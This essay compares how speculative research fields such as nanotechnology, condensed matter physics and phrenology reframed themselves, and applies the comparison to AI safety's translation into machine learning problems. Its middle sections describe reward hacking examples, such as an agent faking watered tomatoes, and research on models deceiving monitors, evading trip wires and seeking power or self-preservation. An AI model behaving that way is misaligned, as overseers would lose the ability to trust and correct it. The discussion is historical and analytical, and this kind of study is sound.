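# When speculative research fields change their name or question to gain acceptance: eight precedents and what they suggest for AI safety

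## What it means to reframe a research agenda

Some research fields begin with a large claim that most established scientists distrust. Researchers reframe such a field when they change its name, question or methods to gain acceptance. They have done this in nanotechnology, consciousness research, the search for life beyond Earth and several other fields, and more recently in AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from AI systems. Researchers often disagree afterwards about whether the field gained more than it lost.

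Nanotechnology attracted heavy government funding, but the engineer who popularised the word, K. Eric Drexler, did not share in the field's success. He popularised it mainly through his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and an essay from Caltech reports near-universal agreement that his work got large numbers of people interested. The US government then built a research programme around the word. Its spending since 2001 totals nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget*. In *The incredible shrinking man*, the journalist Ed Regis (2004) called Drexler both the godfather of nanotechnology and an industry outcast.

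It is hard to say whether nanotechnology succeeded, because a field has at least four parts that can change separately: its name, its research question, its people and its source of funding. In nanotechnology, the name stayed and the other three changed. In other fields, the same people have continued much the same work under a new name.

### Solid state physics and its two heirs

Nobody accused the physics of solids of being pseudoscience, so its history can show how the four parts change without requiring readers to take sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, many American physicists stopped calling their field "solid state physics" and started calling it "condensed matter physics". Joseph Martin's *What's in a Name Change?* (2015) argues that this was much more than the relabelling that physicists and historians commonly take it to be.

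The older name, solid state physics, was itself a compromise. Late in 1943 Roman Smoluchowski, a physicist at General Electric, and five cosigners wrote to 53 colleagues to propose a division of the American Physical Society for the physics of metals. More and more physicists were working in industry, and Smoluchowski wanted them to have a place in the society and a way to talk to academics. The society's council had already turned down a division of industrial physics, on the grounds that its constitution allowed divisions only for subjects and industry was not one. Karl Darrow, the society's secretary, thought metals too narrow and held out for a division covering the whole solid state. The division formed in 1947 under that name, which the theorist Gregory Wannier had said "sounds kind of funny". He had a point, since many of the methods worked just as well on liquids, and a theorist of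 magnetism had little in common with an engineer testing steel except that both studied solids.

Over the following decades, people abandoned the name for two different reasons. Some wanted funding, which was available for work on materials. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) regarded materials as a bottleneck in weapons development, and between 1960 and 1962 it awarded twelve universities contracts for laboratories where physicists would work beside metallurgists, chemists and engineers. Materials science took shape in those laboratories. Others wanted intellectual respect, having put up with jokes about "squalid state physics" and resented having to justify research by the products it might lead to. They adopted "condensed matter", a term that a West German journal had used in its title since the early 1960s. In 1978 the society's council renamed the division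 by 15 votes to 7, though its votes were normally unanimous at the time. The specialists in fluid dynamics had objected that the new name covered their field too.

Taken one at a time, the four parts tell different stories:

- **Name.** The label ran ahead of the research. From 1970 to 1979 only 32 articles in the society's journals had "condensed matter" in their titles or abstracts, against 121 with "solid state" and 1,019 with "solids".
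- **Question.** The physical problems and the methods mostly carried over, while the declared purpose changed. A national survey of physics in 1966 had praised the field chiefly for its technology. The equivalent report in 1986 presented it as a fundamental science and expressly set materials science aside.
- **People.** Many stayed. Smoluchowski himself sat on the 1966 survey committee and again on its successor in 1972, though newcomers wrote the later chapter on condensed matter.
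- **Money.** Industry accounted for 60 percent of solid state funding in 1963. The advocates of condensed matter wanted federal support for basic research with no product specified in advance, and ARPA's money was helping to build materials science instead.

Martin concludes that materials science reproduced the founding spirit of solid state physics more faithfully than condensed matter physics did. It seems a stretch to say that physicists moved to a distinct discipline if the same people apply the same equations to the same substances, and Martin grants the continuity. But his evidence about purpose and money holds whether or not condensed matter physics counts as a new discipline. In 1985, the renamed division was the first place one would have looked for Smoluchowski's project of joining industrial and academic work, but people there were keeping their distance from it. The renamed field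 still did very well, and its division has been the society's largest for decades (Martin, 2019, *When condensed-matter physics became king*).

### Legitimacy and boundary work

The condensed matter physicists wanted prestige. They already had legitimacy, which advocates of a distrusted field lack. A field has legitimacy when journals, universities and funders treat it as real science, whether or not its claims are true.

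The qualification matters because a field can gain legitimacy even if its claims are false, or be denied it even if some are true. In the 1910s and 1920s, promoters of colloid science, the study of finely dispersed mixtures such as gels and milk, presented their subject as a fourth phase of matter and the key to the nature of life. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) cites it as an early case of scientists using a promising label to seek support. Chemists kept the field but dropped the idea of a fourth phase. Phrenology is an example of the opposite case, and its history is also the best introduction to how scientists withhold legitimacy.

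*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) introduced the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to define who and what counts as science. Philosophers had long sought a criterion that separates science from everything else, without agreeing on one. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn instead examined how scientists draw the line in public and what they gain by it. He argued that they emphasize whichever features of science make a particular rival look bad. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as a matter of observed fact when arguing against the clergy. Against engineers, who also had observed facts and had built working steam engines, he described it as the search for the theory behind the facts. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of dishonesty, because science involves both observation and theory.

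Scientists use boundary work for different ends. Tyndall wanted to extend scientists' authority into areas that churchmen and engineers held. Others want to keep control of their own affairs. In 1982, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences opposed security controls on university research, arguing that the research was too basic to be much help to the Soviet military. The use that matters most for a distrusted field is monopoly, where one group keeps posts and authority for itself by calling a competitor a pseudoscientist.

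Phrenology is Gieryn's example of monopoly. Its founder, the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall, taught that the brain is the organ of the mind and consists of separate organs for separate faculties, each with a size that measures its power. Phrenologists went on to read character from bumps on the skull. Their leading advocate in Edinburgh was George Combe, who had a popular reputation as a scientist until about 1820. His opponents had real arguments against him. Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women, but the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists also had their own position to protect, because Combe claimed the study of mind and body together, which cut across the university's division of labour, and invited ordinary people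 to judge the evidence for themselves.

Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, and he could not get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Yet physiological psychologists adopted some of Gall's ideas while still excluding Combe, and no neuroscientist today would dispute the first of Gall's principles. So scientists can accept a claim while excluding its advocates, and may end up with both the useful ideas and the academic posts. Hamilton's result would have counted against Combe even if nobody in Edinburgh had had a career at stake, and none of this means that the anatomists were wrong about phrenology.

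Most boundary work is less public than this and happens in hiring committees and grant offices. The anthropologist David Hess (1992), in *Disciplining Heterodoxy, Circumventing Discipline*, collected accounts of it from American academics who studied extrasensory perception and similar claims. He spoke to twenty of them at a conference in 1990, and thirteen reported some prejudice. These are anecdotes from one side, and one interviewee pointed out that a specialist in parapsychology may simply not be the best candidate for an ordinary psychology post. The most telling accounts describe small reframings on terms set by the gatekeeper. One woman's application to a British public scheme centred on the paranormal, but the scheme accepted her only on condition that she teach about other subjects. One school rejected a course in parapsychology, although it ran one on astrology, while a proposal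 for a course on consciousness studies succeeded.

### Umbrella terms

Advocates can also gain acceptance by putting their work under a label that many other people want to use. Rip and Voß use "umbrella term" for a broad label, such as nanotechnology or ageing research, that links varied research to a promise funders will support.

Scientists want money for work that may not fit existing disciplines, and officials want to fund something they can defend as useful. A loose enough phrase can serve both, because a chemist can read it as permission to continue her work on molecules while an official reads it as a description of a new industry. At first the phrase places no obligation on anyone. Many researchers in the 1990s worked at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre) and were content to call their work materials science or chemistry. When the inventors of the scanning tunnelling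 microscope, which lets researchers image individual atoms, won a Nobel Prize in 1986, neither the press release nor their acceptance speech mentioned nanotechnology.

The next step is what Rip and Voß call a clinching event, when supply and demand meet on one label. For nanotechnology, it was President Clinton's announcement of the National Nanotechnology Initiative in early 2000. Other governments began comparing their budgets with the American one, scientists wrote the word into their proposals, and institutes changed their names to include it. Publishers had launched 18 "nano" journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Journals, centres and degree programmes entrench a label because their editors, directors and students need them to continue, so they remain after the excitement has gone.

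Once an umbrella label brings in funding, it matters who may use it, and boundary work starts again inside the field. That is how Drexler was excluded from nanotechnology, a subject he had made famous. The funding also starts to come with conditions. The Dutch consortium NanoNed, funded from 2003 to 2010, could describe its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to tie much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and politicians pressed it to spend 15 percent of its budget on studying possible risks.

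This account describes the past better than it predicts the future. Rip and Voß admit that nobody can recognise a clinching event until later. Their second case, sustainability research, had not had a single dominant clinching event when they wrote. Its advocates had a good deal of money and several competing labels, none of which had won.

### The test for each case

Judging what happened to a field requires knowing what it was for. A field's founding question is the large, speculative claim or question that its first advocates set it up to investigate. Its working question is the narrower, testable one that researchers study day to day after a reframing. Drexler's founding question was whether people could build molecular machines that manufacture things. The working question that replaced it is how to understand and control matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where it can behave in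 unusual ways, which is how the National Science and Technology Council (2026) defines nanotechnology in its budget supplement. A better coating counts as progress on the working question but may do nothing to answer the founding one.

The fairest guide to a field's founding question is what its first advocates said they wanted to find out before they had a reason to please anybody. Almost every field would seem to have abandoned its founding question if that question were taken from the grandest sentence any early enthusiast wrote, and none would if it were vague enough.

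The test for every field is then who still works on the founding question after the change, who funds them, and what standing they have. The first part counts only people doing research, since a founding question can appear in speeches and grant proposals long after research on it has stopped. Funding matters because a single donor can withdraw, while a public programme with its own reviewers and centres is harder to close. Standing can be judged where Hess found the boundary, by whether a student can write a dissertation on the question and whether a professor who studies it can get tenure. The three answers may differ, as when ten people with private money and no university posts keep a question alive, though perhaps not for long.

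Solid state physics passes the test easily if we apply it to Smoluchowski's professional purpose, since he had more of a purpose than a question. After the split, materials scientists pursued that purpose under a name he had not chosen, with defence money and in their own university centres. But nobody had ever doubted that solids were worth studying. The test is harder for fields whose founding question established scientists thought was foolish or had no answer, and the ones that left enough records to check are unlikely to be a fair sample.

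## How AI risk was restated as machine learning problems

The founding question of AI safety was what would happen if people built a machine more capable than themselves and it pursued goals nobody had intended. Most machine learning researchers thought this question was foolish when they first heard it. From about 2015, some of those who took it seriously tried to restate it as a set of technical problems in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. They hoped this translation strategy would lead researchers with no patience for the original question to recognise these problems and publish on them.

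### The founding question and why researchers dismissed it

People have worried about AI risk for about as long as AI has existed. In a 1960 essay, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable (Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, traces the modern field of AI safety to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000.

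The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so such a system would have reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. If it were much more capable than people, it would probably succeed. Bostrom had illustrated this since 2003 with a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into paperclips. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and who wrote in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

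David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics saw AI risk as "very fringe". Some thought dangerous AI was too far off to matter. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others dismissed it as philosophy. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, began speaking about the risk in 2013, but many younger researchers considered him part of an older school that machine learning had overtaken. His warnings also came soon after neural networks started to work well, in 2012, and the researchers who had championed them through years of little success did not want to hear that this progress might be dangerous.

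Another, more practical objection was that even a researcher who accepted the risk could not see what to do about it, since nobody had a superintelligent machine to run tests on. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) acknowledged that many researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. Restating AI risk as machine learning problems responded to this objection but mostly did not address the others.

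### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Russell and two colleagues published a broad list of research priorities in 2015, alongside an open letter that thousands of people signed. The standard example of restating AI risk as machine learning problems, however, is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them had already written informally about AI safety, and one of those two, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks. So at least some of the people who restated the worry came from the community that held it.

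Chris Olah, one of the six, explained the purpose in a Google blog post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016). He wrote that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and that he thought it essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. He called the problems "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to imprecise speculation. They expected empirical work on present systems to help with both short-term and long-term risks. The strategy depended on that expectation, which they had no way to test in 2016.

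"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The definition covers both a hypothetical paperclip maximizer and a faulty vacuum cleaner. It excludes deliberate misuse and any harm that the designer foresaw and accepted.

Amodei and colleagues then sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, or have a good objective that is too expensive to check often, or have a good objective and a system that learns badly. This gave them five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

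- Negative side effects (wrong objective): the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Reward hacking (wrong objective): a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight (expensive checks): the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people cannot check every decision.
- Safe exploration (bad learning): while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
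- Distributional shift (bad learning): habits that the robot learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Machine learning researchers had already written a lot about the last two problems, but much less about the first two, which are closest to Bostrom's argument. Worries were easiest to restate as machine learning problems when they overlapped with work the field was already doing.

### How two worries became experiments

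Bostrom's paperclip machine harms people because its objective gives them no weight, and the robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" breaks a vase for the same reason. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything in a building that a robot should leave alone, so Amodei and colleagues looked for a general penalty on changing the environment.

The simplest version subtracts from the robot's reward the distance d(s, s₀) between the current state of the world, s, and its starting state, s₀. A robot trained this way would try to prevent all change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. This isolates the robot's effects, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box.

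*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also discusses penalising an agent for being in a position to have large effects. One information-theoretic measure of this is empowerment, which is roughly how precisely an agent's choices determine what happens next. But empowerment ignores the size of the effects. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not.

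None of these penalties worked as written, but researchers could study how each one failed. Amodei and colleagues proposed a test in a toy world where an agent has to move a block past a group of vases. The layout changes every time, and nobody tells the agent to avoid the vases. The experimenter checks whether an agent trained with a general penalty learns to avoid them anyway.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of small worlds along these lines, built by a team at DeepMind. The team trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and kept a separate score, hidden from the agent, for what the designers wanted. In the side-effects world, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and a careless agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again. Neither of the two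 standard agents the team tried solved the set satisfactorily.

Reward hacking was restated in the same way. Theorists had worried about "wireheading", where a system seizes control of its own reward signal. This is alarming when a person supplies the reward, because the system then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues grouped this idea with more ordinary examples. Agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that kept time had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. A robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

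"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments with more realistic versions of the "delusion box", an earlier thought experiment in which an agent can distort its own perceptions so that its reward looks high. Leike and colleagues built a version in which an agent earns reward for watering tomatoes but can also step onto a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, and anyone can count how often it chooses the bucket.

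These experiments show that the mechanism exists. They are much weaker evidence about what a highly capable system would do, because an agent in a tomato garden has nobody to coerce and cannot detect that it is being watched. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this gap when they proposed trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that set off an alarm if the agent exploits them. They noted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and do harm elsewhere.

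### What the two main papers say about catastrophe

*Concrete Problems* referred only briefly to the founding question. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book and, near the end, gave a paragraph to a "Futurist Community" that included MIRI, whose work they called more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning. In their conclusion, they called small accidents a very concrete threat and said that the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. A reader who thought superintelligence was nonsense could have accepted nearly every sentence, as they presumably intended.

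Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised and expanded the list. It grouped the problems into four areas: robustness to rare events and attackers, monitoring, alignment with human values, and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning to improve the surroundings in which people run AI, for instance through better cyberdefence. Some of the problems had emerged with newer systems. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 had picked up arithmetic without explicit training in it, so developers could no longer assume they knew what their models could do.

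"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) came closer to the founding question on several points than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had. It said that advanced systems might learn to deceive people without any malice, because deception wins approval, and might hide this from their monitors as Volkswagen's cars hid their emissions. It also listed self-preservation and power-seeking among the unintended goals that researchers should try to detect. But the accidents it described in the main text were familiar ones, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and Chernobyl.

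The phrase "permanent catastrophes" appears only in an appendix, where the team graded twelve problems by how important, neglected and tractable they were. Five received the top grade for importance, which was reserved for work that would directly reduce the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe. These included detecting hidden abilities in AI systems and preventing systems from gaming their objectives.

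The grades for neglect are less favourable to the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues put adversarial robustness, the defence of models against doctored inputs, among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, but machine learning researchers had practical reasons to study it anyway. The vase problem, a small-scale version of Bostrom's argument, had not caught on. Its heading, unintended consequences, had few papers and the lowest grade for tractability. These grades are one team's rough judgment.

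### A succession of labels

Yudkowsky's early name for the goal was "Friendly AI". Around 2015, "AI safety" replaced it. The new term covered both preventing self-driving car crashes and keeping superintelligent machines from killing everyone, so people with no opinion about human extinction could call themselves safety researchers.

That breadth became a nuisance for people who wanted to talk specifically about extinction, and many of them moved to "AI alignment", the problem of getting a system's goals to match what people intend. By 2021 this was the more popular and more specific term. AI companies then used methods from alignment research to make chatbots helpful and polite, and "alignment" broadened too. In 2021 a researcher might have said he worked on safety to make clear that he was not one of the alignment people, but by 2026 he might say he worked on alignment to distance himself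 from the safety people.

Others tried names that would be harder to broaden. Andrew Critch and David Krueger put "human existential safety" in the title of a 2020 research agenda, and a few years later Yudkowsky and others online began using "notkilleveryoneism". The second name is unlikely to be diluted, but researchers are also unlikely to use it in grant applications.

"Safety" now has at least three meanings among researchers, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini. The broadest covers any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. Many researchers endorse roughly this definition when asked, but in practice use the word only for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies and reduces hazards in engineered systems. Bostrom's theoretical arguments helped found the field,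 but Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the engineering definition would exclude them because they do not use an engineer's methods.

They favour the broadest definition. It would let people judge each project by the harm it might prevent, and would bring researchers on social harms into policy discussions that often leave them out. That seems reasonable if the goal is to reduce harm overall, but loss of control would have to compete with every other harm for money and attention, and it is the hardest of them to measure.

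The same ambiguity appeared in policy. Wang notes that a model could satisfy California's 2024 safety bill, which dealt with mass casualties and very large financial damage, and still fail the White House's 2022 principles, which also covered discrimination. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs would not consider that threat existential.

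Britain and the United States both announced AI Safety Institutes around the time of that summit, and both dropped the word "safety" in 2025. In February the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

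Researchers had adopted "safety" because it sounded moderate, but within a decade it had become a political liability, partly because its meaning had widened to include bias. Some people who cared about the founding question remained after the names changed. Transformer reports that Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, was head of safety at the American centre after the change. In July 2025 the British institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

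### Two criticisms from outside

Some alignment researchers, such as John Wentworth, worry that their colleagues have drifted towards easy problems. Critics outside the field complain instead that its founding question has gained too much influence.

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI, and several co-authors made the best-known version of this case in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe a single community held together by effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), concern for the far future and the study of existential risk. They examine how it sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. On their account, the papers help build the community as well as report findings, and its members bring a mixture of moral conviction and factual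 claims into companies and governments. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed has since complained that a niche set of ideas has captured policymakers' imaginations and draws far more funding than work on everyday harms.

There is good evidence for the close ties. Transformer reports that its own main funder, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has alone put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer also describes a small community in which researchers, funders and company staff are often friends or partners.

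But where an idea comes from is poor evidence about whether it is true, and Wiener and Russell reached similar worries without belonging to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The criticism from Ahmed and colleagues is strongest where evidence is thin. Opponents of phrenology could settle a dispute by measuring, but many claims about future AI have had to rest on the judgment of a few well-connected people.

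The sociological paper *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented in August 2026, describes AI safety more favourably, as a trading zone between universities, companies, non-profits and governments, where vague terms help people with different aims work together. That may well explain why the field grew, but it does not show that the field's claims are sound.

The other criticism concerns the translated problems. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real cases. For safe exploration they used two fatal crashes. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman after failing to identify her as she crossed the road, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. In the terms of *Concrete Problems* this looks like a system that needed better supervision during learning, but Uber's managers already had a way to review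 what drivers were doing and rarely used it. Federal investigators put much of the blame on the company's safety culture. In the second crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot but had come to rely on it too heavily to step in.

Raji and Dobbe's other cases fit less well. For side effects they chose a lawsuit over Netflix's exposure of private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. No AI agent caused that harm. Raji and Dobbe would say this is their point, because a company can knowingly put its interests ahead of its customers', and a definition of accidents that assumes a well-meaning designer cannot describe that. For scalable oversight they chose IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. The problem there seems to have been mainly missing data. Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles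 because privacy law kept patient records out of reach, and it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer.

Amodei and colleagues have a partial defence, because they said they were covering only accidents and expressed support for work on privacy, fairness and policy. Hendrycks and colleagues later discussed how well-run organisations avoid disasters and how competition had led Boeing to cut corners, but the research they proposed was still mostly technical. Critics find this insufficient because *Concrete Problems* set the agenda, and the topics it left out were then treated as the concern of other fields. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) renews the argument with lessons from past engineering disasters, and recommends measures such as senior safety posts and rewards for employees who raise doubts.

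Raji and Dobbe also want researchers to validate safety problems inductively, from real cases. That is a good rule for cars and hospitals, where there are many cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and even with that many cases it claims only that certain harms and failures occur together, not that one causes the other. There are no cases of losing control to a superintelligent system, so a field that followed the rule strictly would have to wait for the first one before it could validate the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a saying that aviation regulations "are written in blood" and object that learning this way cannot prevent the first catastrophe.

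## Three views of what reframing does to a field

Researchers who take the founding question of AI safety seriously still disagree about what the translation strategy did to it. On the loss view, a field that reframes itself tends to lose its founding question to easier work. On the entry view, a working question brings in people, methods and standing that researchers can later use to return to the founding question. On the results view, findings and outside events decide a field's fate, and names matter little. These views imply different outcomes after a field changes its name or question, so the history of older fields can count for or against them.

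### The loss view

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares his colleagues to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the park where he lost them is dark. He had hoped that alignment researchers would agree on a set of problems and methods and then progress much faster. By December 2024 he thought most of them had settled on problems that were easy to work on and unlikely to matter for humanity's survival. He mostly takes this for granted in the essay and asks how it happened.

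Wentworth's main answer is selection, which he illustrates with two imagined computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. He gets a small result, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him because they can see that he has produced something, while neither person's contribution to humanity's survival is easy to measure. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left will be working on problems like Bob's. Wentworth grants that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones.

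Companies choose among theories in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive, Sam, who wants to win the race to advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. Eliezer, a safety thinker, tells him that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another safety thinker, Paul, has views that might permit racing if interpreted loosely. Sam adopts Paul's theory because it is more convenient.

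Wentworth adds a model of flinching to explain why newcomers drift towards easy problems before anyone has rewarded them for it, which selection doesn't explain. Carol takes up the same problem as Alice and notices that a system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. Tampering would hide failures, so people couldn't find and fix them one by one. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards on the grounds that perhaps the full problem is impossible or near-term AI systems will solve it. Wentworth blames recruitment through effective altruist student clubs. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

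Selection is the more convincing explanation, because it doesn't require guessing what other people are thinking. Flinching is almost impossible to refute, since any reason Carol gives for her choice counts as a rationalisation. One later reviewer dismissed the essay as "armchair psychologizing". Another wrote that much of what Wentworth objects to is sensible prioritisation of solvable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. A more favourable reviewer liked the flinching model but thought people could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the big problem.

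The alignment researcher Leo Gao gave the best reply. He wrote that most work in every field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. He compared Wentworth to the linguists and vision researchers who used to say that neural networks only matched surface patterns and so contributed nothing to real intelligence. They were partly right about the pattern matching but wrong to conclude that the networks weren't progress. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work became popular, and Gao pointed out that AI researchers had also ignored or disliked several papers that now look like the most important, including the GPT-2 paper. Wentworth then conceded more than his essay suggests, saying he thought interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about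 ten times as long as it seemed to have.

Richard Ngo thinks the translation strategy caused damage through the concepts it used. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) describes two groups with different basic concepts. Machine learning researchers assumed that a designer sets a system's goal by choosing its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. In those terms, it made little sense to talk about situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it), or even about giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language.

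Alignment researchers worked hard to reword such concepts, and Ngo thinks they sometimes confused themselves in the process. "Goal misgeneralization", for example, implies that a system has drawn the wrong lesson from its training, but he says the original worry was that nothing defines which lesson is correct. He criticizes one of his own papers too, and calls the push for engagement a "significant mistake". But he grants that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise, and that one rewording, Owain Evans's "out-of-context reasoning", seems to have led to interesting experiments.

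Ngo goes further in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), arguing that alignment researchers sped up the technology they were worried about. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Paul Christiano and others justified it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. Ngo says the next step more or less never came, while the technique helped produce ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has replied that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Ngo doubts this, because OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with feedback to one more than 100 times its size trained without it. If he is right, the people who took up this working question not only neglected the founding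 question but also made it more urgent.

The loss view predicts that the share of researchers working on the founding question will fall after a reframing and stay low, even as funding and jobs increase. It would be wrong if the share recovered once the field was secure. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goals and decision-making that MIRI favoured, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 to 32.5 percent. The combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 to 60 percent.

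That seems to clearly support Wentworth, but the early percentages may rest on very few papers. They match 6 and 19 papers out of 34, and *Whose Safety?* marks the shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers. Six papers would also be 0.6 percent of a thousand, so the same few theorists could have kept working while the field grew. Agent foundations is also only one way to approach the founding question, and some work on threat modelling may address it more directly.

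### The entry view

A supporter of the entry view can accept most of what Wentworth says about selection. Funders would have given up on Alice whatever the field called itself, and a field that nobody will hire for may lose its founding question anyway. The entry view depends on whether Bob, once he has a post and some students, is secure enough to work on Alice's problem.

In the mid-2010s, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had to decide how to help such a field grow. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), its researcher Luke Muehlhauser examined how other young fields had grown. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, so they are not a random sample. He mainly concluded that people have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as funding workshops, fellowships, professorships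 and research centres, and that these often work.

Bioethics is the case he studied most thoroughly. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, with perhaps $10–20 million from philanthropists by the end of the 1970s. When government commissions and courts needed experts, bioethicists were available to advise them. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 about 84 percent of schools did. This is good evidence that early money and posts can help a field later, but weaker evidence for reframing, because the bioethicists were filling a gap that doctors had left and didn't have to set their own question aside.

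Muehlhauser's evidence about offending neighbouring scientists comes from two fields that grew very slowly. Molecular nanotechnology pursued Drexler's molecular machines, and cryonics preserves people at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people by 2017, after some fifty years. Advocates in both fields courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged the scientists closest to them. This annoyed chemists and cryobiologists (who study living things at low temperatures), some of whom also wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in large sums of money.

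The cryobiologists' response was unusually direct boundary work. They repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, and stopped only when the cryonicists threatened to sue. Their professional societies passed over members with ties to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and amended the bylaws to keep new ones out. Cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. They also urged the California Board of Funeral Directors and Embalmers, in writing, to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. All of this comes from a history by a cryonicist, who, as Muehlhauser notes, may be biased.

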